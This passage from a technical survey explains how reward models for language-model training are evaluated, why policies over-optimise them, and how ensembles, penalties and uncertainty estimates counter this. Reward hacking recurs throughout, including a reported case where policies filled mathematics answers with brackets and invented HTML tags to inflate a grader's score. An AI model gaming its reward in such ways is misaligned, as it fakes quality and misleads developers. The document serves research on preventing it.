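Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The benchmark score correlated with the results at 0.87. It was a much weaker predictor of results with PPO, which they ran with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO training. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to roughly the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. The benchmark could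 therefore identify poor reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones.

Some high-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. This happened mainly when the reward model and the policy were built from different versions of a language model, even though both versions descended from Llama 3.1. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading that reward model. Their results may still overstate PPO's performance, because they report each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

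Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar gap between best-of-n and PPO in a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed in each copy. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect predictors of it. To measure success, they divided the gain in gold reward from training a policy on a predictor by the gain from training it on the gold reward directly.

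Reward model accuracy had a rank correlation with success of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. Some reward models with similar accuracy led to very different policies. In mathematics, the correlation between accuracy and success on the same category of prompts was 0.61 under best-of-n and 0.15 under PPO.

Accuracy best predicted success with best-of-n when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, and with PPO when they compared good answers with middling ones. The difference probably arises because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers. Tests with more answers per prompt predicted success better, even with the same annotation budget.

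Several benchmarks published in 2026 try to improve on these predictions:

- *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were compared, so a few swaps in the ranking could account for the difference. The best-of-n results themselves measure how closely the selected answers resemble a reference counsellor's wording.
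- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's preferences, reports higher correlations than other benchmarks with both best-of-n and PPO results.
- *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted the trained policy's performance only weakly. A score that also takes the soundness of the reasons into account correlated with it at 0.947 on one dataset, HelpSteer3.

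The *R-Align* result suggests that a reward model's correct judgment is of little use in training if the model reached it by a shortcut such as counting words.

### When accurate scores are too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested whether RewardBench 2 models were right about as often as those gaps implied. Accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but not always. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gaps also affect how fast a policy learns.

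Their central quantity is the reward variance. For a given prompt, it's the average squared distance between the predicted reward of the policy's answers and their mean:

Var = E[ (r̂(x, y) − r̄)² ], where y comes from the policy and r̄ is the mean of r̂ over its answers

Reward variance is low when the answers the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score. It can be low even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

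To see why low variance slows training, take a simple policy with one adjustable number for each answer, which sets how likely that answer is. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for answer y is

π(y) · ( r̂(y) − r̄ )

The first factor is close to zero for a very unlikely answer, and the second is close to zero for a likely answer that scores about the same as the others. When the variance is low, every answer falls into one of these two groups, so the policy hardly changes.

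Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 produces a gradient of 0.2 for the good answer. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has the same accuracy but produces a gradient of 0.005, which is 40 times smaller.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, other things being equal. The result holds for both the predicted and the true reward. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the gradient can't start small and then grow quickly. The researchers do this by showing that the higher derivatives are also small.

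They prove two further results for simple policies with one number per answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training take arbitrarily long, and an inaccurate one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but improves the true reward quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good answer far above all the others, so its mistakes about the rest hardly matter. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another policy's likely answers.

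Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for it, which helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They built five reward models from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale so that the variances would be comparable.

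| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved more slowly when trained on the squeezed gold reward than when trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The advantage didn't last, because with longer training on a learned reward model the gold reward levels off sooner and may fall.

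After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward. Accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated at −0.28, and accuracy on UltraFeedback's at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six reward models. Razin and colleagues designed one of the six to be accurate and slow, and they note that the relationship depends on which reward models are included.

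The table also suggests a remedy. Replacing half of the UltraFeedback answers with Pythia's own raised the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.555 and accuracy on Pythia's answers from 58.7% to 64.0%, while accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers barely changed. Multiplying every score by a constant would also raise the variance, but Razin and colleagues warn that this can cause other problems. It also acts like a lower β, which weakens the protection against the reward model's errors.

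Wen, Lou and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own answers. The results may differ because the two groups trained their reward models differently. Wen, Lou and colleagues used the same answers with different numbers of reversed labels, so a worse model was probably worse everywhere. Razin and colleagues trained their models on different answers, so each was good at judging different things. Commercial and public reward models also differ in their training data, so the experiment by Razin and colleagues is closer to the choice a developer faces.

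High reward variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several starting policies, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised the predicted reward the most, but the gold reward did not rise accordingly.

### What reward models learn in place of quality

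Length is the best-documented feature that reward models learn in place of quality. The baseline reward model in *ODIN* was 70.1% accurate overall. Its accuracy was 86.8% when raters had preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3%, worse than chance, when they had preferred the shorter one.

*ODIN* proposes separating length from quality inside the reward model by having the final layer output two scores. During training, the sum of the scores is fitted to the raters' choices, while extra terms in the loss push one score to track the answer's length and the other to have no correlation with it. The developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the other.

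*ODIN* reduced the rank correlation between reward score and answer length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The paper also compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, so that length couldn't decide the result. Eight college students preferred the policies trained with *ODIN* at all three lengths tested, and by a larger margin for longer answers.

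Simpler remedies helped less. Subtracting a penalty for each token improved the balance between quality and length, but not as much as *ODIN*. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but also kept the policy close to its starting point, so quality improved less. With GPT-4 as the judge, tightening PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy added about 2.5 points on a scale where 50 means parity with the untrained model.

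*ODIN* didn't remove the bias entirely. Its accuracy was 82.4% when raters preferred the longer answer and 45.4% when they preferred the shorter one. One possible reason is that training removes the correlation with length across a batch of answers to many different prompts, whereas raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Another is that longer answers often contain more of what raters want, which would make some of the gap legitimate. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because they only measure agreement with the raters' choices.

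*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for a wider range of unintended features. It studied a small public reward model from OpenAssistant before and after training on 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. GPT-4 labelled every conversation for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoiler" features that the reward model might learn by accident.

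The researchers then used regression to estimate the feature imprint, which is how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant. Training changed the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, so the reward model learned to favor harmless answers, as intended. The imprint of eloquence shrank from 1.40 to 0.81, but an eloquent answer still scored almost a point higher than an otherwise similar one.

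To test whether style could change the rankings, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that a correct ranking turned into a wrong one rose by 13%. The effect on a single pair is modest, but a policy in training can adjust its tone in every answer.

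Even before the rewriting, the reward model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs, although it had trained on this dataset. On 8% of the pairs, it agreed with them before the training but disagreed afterwards. Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. GPT-4's labels supported the raters' choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the raters both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it disagreed with them both times.

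The agreement between GPT-4 and the reward model means that part of the 26% could be rating error that the reward model didn't reproduce. If so, matching the raters in those cases would have raised the reward model's accuracy score but made it a worse model. The agreement doesn't prove the raters wrong, because GPT-4 and the reward model may share a bias. Revel and colleagues suggest labelling the features in preference data so that developers can balance the unintended ones before training, but they didn't test whether this works.

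## What happens to the true reward when the prediction is maximised

A policy that keeps raising its predicted reward eventually stops improving and often gets worse. Finding when this starts takes many human ratings, because the changes in quality are small and each stage of training needs its own ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as correct.

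### A reward model in the raters' place

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to score pairs of the policy's answers to the same prompt, and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each small reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with both that model and the gold model. The policy never received the gold scores.

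To make the results comparable, they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and they rescaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what happens as best-of-n searches through more answers using a reward model with 12 million parameters.

| Answers searched | Answer with the highest predicted reward | Predicted reward | Gold reward |
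|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The predicted reward never falls as the search grows, because a larger search replaces the best answer only when it finds one with a higher score. The gold reward goes up and down irregularly on a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

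### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They then looked for simple formulas that fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to each curve, so this β is not the KL penalty weight. Since d² is the KL divergence, the best-of-n formula is a gain that grows with the square root of the divergence, minus a loss that grows in proportion to the divergence.

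The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 sampled answers to reach. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of gold reward.

| Answers searched (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
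| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these invented coefficients, 16 answers give four fifths of the maximum gain in true reward, and sampling 43 times the optimal number of answers loses only 7% of that maximum. A developer who uses best-of-n with a few dozen answers would never reach the point where the true reward starts to fall.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The peak's position is very sensitive to α/β because the ratio is in an exponent. With α = 1, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats when β = 0.4 and at 106 nats when β = 0.3. The curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect its formula to hold near the start of training.

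The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the predicted reward.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, and also much further before the gold reward fell. When the gold reward is plotted against the predicted reward instead, the two methods look similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

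### Why the gold reward falls

Random error alone would not produce a decline. Suppose the predicted reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing an answer with a high prediction then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. On average, the gold reward rises by a fixed share of the rise in the prediction:

share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

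If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the share is 0.8. The prediction overestimates the gold reward, but pushing the prediction higher still increases the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

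This explanation also suggests why fresh ratings help, as they did in the Pong experiment. If we assume for simplicity that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up, then splitting training into k equal stages, and retraining the reward model before each new one, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, using four stages instead of one would add about 2.5, more than the 1.8 gained in a single stage. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

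### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In the best-of-n formula, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β, which made the gold reward decline later and less steeply.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data always helped, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Repeating the same data helped less than adding new data. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the held-out loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing, whereas one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass the threshold, but this may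 be specific to the set-up, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between predicted and gold reward was almost the same. These results suggest that the larger policy was no better at finding the reward model's mistakes, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

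Most surprisingly, runs with a KL penalty reached the same gold reward as runs without one at a given distance from the starting policy, even though their predicted reward was higher. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings, and the penalty did help in a later experiment, described below.

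### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint from September 2026, derived one from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats. The average gain in gold reward over the reference policy is then at most

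σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The quantity p describes how far comparisons for one prompt carry over to other prompts. At p = 1, every comparison gives information about every prompt.

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. One argument uses only the divergence budget. The reference policy picks responses without knowing their rewards, so the reward it gets is normally distributed. A standard inequality relates an average under one distribution to an average under another and to the KL divergence between them. It gives, for any positive number t,

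gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This limit applies even to a policy chosen using the exact gold rewards.

The other argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected gain is zero. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response that appeared in a comparison. The best of N independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit.

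Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and ranks them all by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses no more than K nats. If p = 1 and both K and M are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

With p = 1 and a large K, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the bound from 4.17σ to 5.16σ, about 24%. Doubling it from 4.17σ would take about 650 trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that a budget K much larger than log(1 + 2pM) is wasted, because the data then determines the bound.

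In the formula, the gold reward levels off but does not decline. The reward model in Aouad and colleagues' construction scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and maximising this score can never lower the average gold reward, however few comparisons there are. Scarce data alone therefore cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward model must also give unfamiliar answers higher scores than the evidence supports.

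### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold rewards and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. The training data contained 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and they varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on each of 128 new prompts and recorded each trained model's highest average gold reward at any n.

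They fitted these peaks with a + b√(log M), where a and b are free constants. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three sizes of reward model. Replacing best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled answers, gave almost the same fits. When they added noise to the gold model's choices, which changed a third of the labels, the formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

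These figures support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more strongly than the exact formula. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, plain log M fitted about as well as the formula (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger reward models, the formula fitted statistically significantly better when the labels had no noise. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted far worse, at 80% and 57% for the smallest reward model. Each fit has only ten points, and because its constants are free, it tests the shape of the curve but not the size of the predicted gain.

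The size also depends on p, which the experiment didn't measure. A search of 8,192 answers has a KL divergence of about 8 nats. If p were 1, the divergence budget would become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and the bound would stop rising. The measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons, which fits the theory only if p is below about 0.005.

Aouad and colleagues checked the assumption of normally distributed rewards on four prompts, using 8,192 answers to each. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22). This skew matters little for the upper limit, which requires only that exceptionally good answers be no more common than a normal distribution implies. It matters more for the claim that a policy can get close to the limit, because the best of many answers will have a lower reward if the tail of good answers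 is short.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem, and the shape of each distribution doesn't test it. In the theory, a response that nobody compared offers no expected gain, yet all the gain in the experiment came from such responses, because the test prompts were new. Reward models work only because similar answers have similar rewards. In the extreme case where the gold reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, a few thousand comparisons could determine the weights, and the reward model could then rank every possible answer. The limit on data would almost disappear, leaving only σ√(2K). The good fit is therefore an interesting regularity that the proof doesn't explain.

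### When errors have heavy tails

The two curves and the bound describe averages over fairly well-behaved scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a reward model is usually about right but occasionally enormously wrong. They write the predicted reward as the true reward plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

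With a heavy-tailed predicted reward, a policy can reach any average prediction while staying as close as it likes to the reference policy. It does this by giving a tiny probability to answers with enormous errors. Suppose the policy makes predicted rewards above t occur with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about 10 points or more to the average prediction, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were to begin with:

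| Threshold t | New probability | KL cost if the old probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The KL divergence from the reference policy stays near 10 nats with the light tail but shrinks towards zero with the heavy tail. At InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, the policy in the first row would incur a penalty of 0.003 points for a gain of 10 in predicted reward. It behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

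The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They consider the bad outcome more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its predicted reward only by using its limited divergence more efficiently.

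They also measured the tails of two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. For one of the reward models, the results on random strings of tokens were less clear. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average prediction by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

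If the errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true reward are not independent. In their example, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. These errors are normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, with a mean of zero. An extremely high score still almost always belongs to a mediocre answer, so maximising the score returns the policy to average quality.

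*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) answers the same question for best-of-n, assuming that the true reward is bounded. If the error is normally distributed and independent of the true reward, increasing n always helps. If the error's tail falls off exponentially, the gain levels off. If the error is heavy-tailed, the true reward eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen answer, because the highest score is then almost entirely error. The true reward can fall even below that level if the errors are normal but largest for bad answers. In one simulation of this kind, the true reward eventually fell even though the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

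Such failures were rare on real answers. Gui and colleagues found them only in code generation, in public data covering four language models and five kinds of checkable task. But this data has 32 answers per question, so the search went no further than 2.5 nats, well below the 6.25-nat peak in the worked example. They also prove that no test with a limited number of answers can rule out a decline in a larger search.

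Developers who suspect heavy tails can limit the range of the reward, which makes the tail harmless but discards information when real outcomes vary enormously, as trading profits do. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses the distribution of predicted rewards near their maximum to adjust how cautiously best-of-n selects an answer. Gui and colleagues use answers of known quality to check whether the top-scoring ones are better than average, and reduce the size of the search where they aren't.

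*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has raised each answer's probability, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the factor itself and then takes the logarithm. For the two heavy-tailed policies in the table, the KL divergence is 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the penalty on these policies is no longer small. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the predicted and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

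### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

A penalty on divergence limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the reward model is accurate for the answers it moves towards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to guide the policy towards answers that the reward model scores accurately. Their method needs only one reward model, whereas another remedy combines several.

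Ackermann and colleagues argue that badly overrated answers often sit on sharp peaks of the predicted reward, where a small change to the answer makes the score drop. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a sharp peak must be an error. Suppose the predicted rewards of two nearly identical answers differ by more than 2 points, while their true rewards differ by at most 0.2. The reward model then predicts that raters will prefer one answer at least 88% of the time, when the correct figure is at most 55%. Ackermann and colleagues prove that this error adds at least 2 × (0.88 − 0.55)², or about 0.22, to the reward model's average loss on such pairs.

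To avoid sharp peaks, they subtract a penalty from the training objective:

J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the policy's average predicted reward, and its gradient, ∇J, measures how fast J changes as the policy's parameters change. The penalty favours policies whose predicted reward stays stable when the parameters change slightly. To estimate the penalty's effect without much computation, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

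The method did better than a KL penalty on two different tasks. On general instructions, GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preference labels and also judged the final answers against reference answers. On school mathematics, a small language model with access to the correct solution graded the policy's work during training, and the test measured whether the final answers were correct.

| Training | Instructions, 0.5B policy: win rate | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B policy: accuracy | Mathematics, 1.5B |
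|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies in the mathematics task learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the grader's score. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems.

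In the instruction results, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, and runs with a KL penalty still beat runs without one by 4 to 9 percentage points. Gao and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and different models, found that a KL penalty is no better than stopping early. The value of the penalty therefore probably depends on the set-up.

For the two smaller policies, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty on instructions by only 1.6 points. Its advantage was larger when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, it did slightly worse than a KL penalty whose reference policy was regularly replaced with the current one. The proof also assumes that answers can vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, and it is not obvious how to measure the distance between two texts.

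Gradient regularisation may also fail if the reward model is wrong over a wide range of answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could then favour broad, flat regions of overrated answers, although they saw no case of this. A general bias towards long answers might create such a region, since removing one sentence from a very long answer would hardly change its score.

### What a gold model leaves out

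A gold model is right by definition, so an experiment that uses one measures only prediction error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because over-optimisation can also come from a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, which their design doesn't capture.

In the earlier example with three answers, if a gold model had learned the raters' judgements perfectly, the gold reward would rise by 0.5 when the policy switched from the padded answer to the persuasive one, while the true reward would fall from 0.3 to 0. The true reward can therefore peak earlier than the gold reward, or never rise at all.

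The design also measures prediction error imperfectly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the smaller reward models were all versions of GPT-3, so the gold model could overrate the same answers as the smaller ones, and the curves would then understate the decline. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and reward models from the Qwen family. But any gold model is trained on a limited set of answers, so when optimisation produces very unusual text, the gold score is only a guess at what raters would have said. The shape of the curves may carry over to human raters, but the number of nats at which the gold reward peaks probably doesn't.

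The mathematics task avoids both problems because its standard is the correct answer, not another model's score. Its results reflect both prediction error and rating error, but this kind of test works only for questions with checkable answers.

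## Reward models that report their uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. A score of 0.9 may be based on thousands of ratings of similar answers or on none, and training uses the score the same way in either case. Over-optimisation happens mostly on answers unlike the rated ones, so several groups have built reward models that also estimate how wrong each score could be.

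A reward model's uncertainty estimate has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited preference data, and more ratings reduce it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report their uncertainty, focuses on this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the raters. If raters are evenly split between two answers, the next rater's choice stays unpredictable however many ratings the developers collect. A predicted preference of 50% can reflect either kind.

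### Measuring the doubt

The simplest method is an ensemble, a set of k reward models that learn the same task from different random starting points. Their mean is the estimate, and their variance measures the doubt:

r̄(x, y) = (1/k) Σ r̂ᵢ(x, y)

V(x, y) = (1/k) Σ ( r̂ᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y) )²

The ratings force all k models to agree on familiar answers. On unfamiliar ones, nothing does, so their random differences show up as variance.

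Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so the variance between their scores can overstate their uncertainty. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 7 and 6, the models are equivalent, yet the variance of their scores for each answer is 6.25. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each rated pair, which centres every prompt's scores near zero. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by training a model that takes both answers as input and predicts only the difference between their scores.

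A cheaper method needs only one reward model. The final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state, h. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the doubt from how well the rated answers cover the direction in which h points:

U(x, y) = b · √( hᵀ M⁻¹ h ), where M = cI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ

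The sum runs over all the rated answers, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the overall width. Suppose h has two numbers, c is 1, and the data contains 100 answers with h = (1, 0) and one with h = (0, 1). M then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. The doubt is 0.10b for a new answer with h = (1, 0) and 0.71b for a new answer with h = (0, 1).

This version of M counts each answer separately, so features that are always the same for both answers in a pair look well covered, even though comparisons provide no information about them.

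The Bayesian version, which Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use, treats the trained weights ŵ as the centre of a normal distribution of plausible weights:

w ~ N(ŵ, H⁻¹), so that the variance of an answer's score is hᵀ H⁻¹ h

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Where the loss is nearly flat, many other weights would fit the ratings almost as well, so the variance is large. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too big to compute for a whole network. Cercola and colleagues compute it only for the final layer, which has about 512 weights.

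Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive a conventional confidence interval and allow some raters to be more reliable than others. In their model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

σ( s · (r_A − r_B) )

where s depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. A rater with a large s nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer, one with s = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative s tends to pick the worse answer. With n comparisons, the 95% interval for an answer's reward is

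r̂(x, y) ± 1.96 · √( hᵀ S h / n )

S is large in directions where the comparisons provide little information, and it also accounts for the uncertainty from estimating s. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the interval's width. On simulated data that followed the model's assumptions, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 92% to 95% of the time.

All three last-layer formulas treat the network's features as fixed, so they can measure uncertainty about how much weight a feature should get, but not about whether the features capture what matters to raters.

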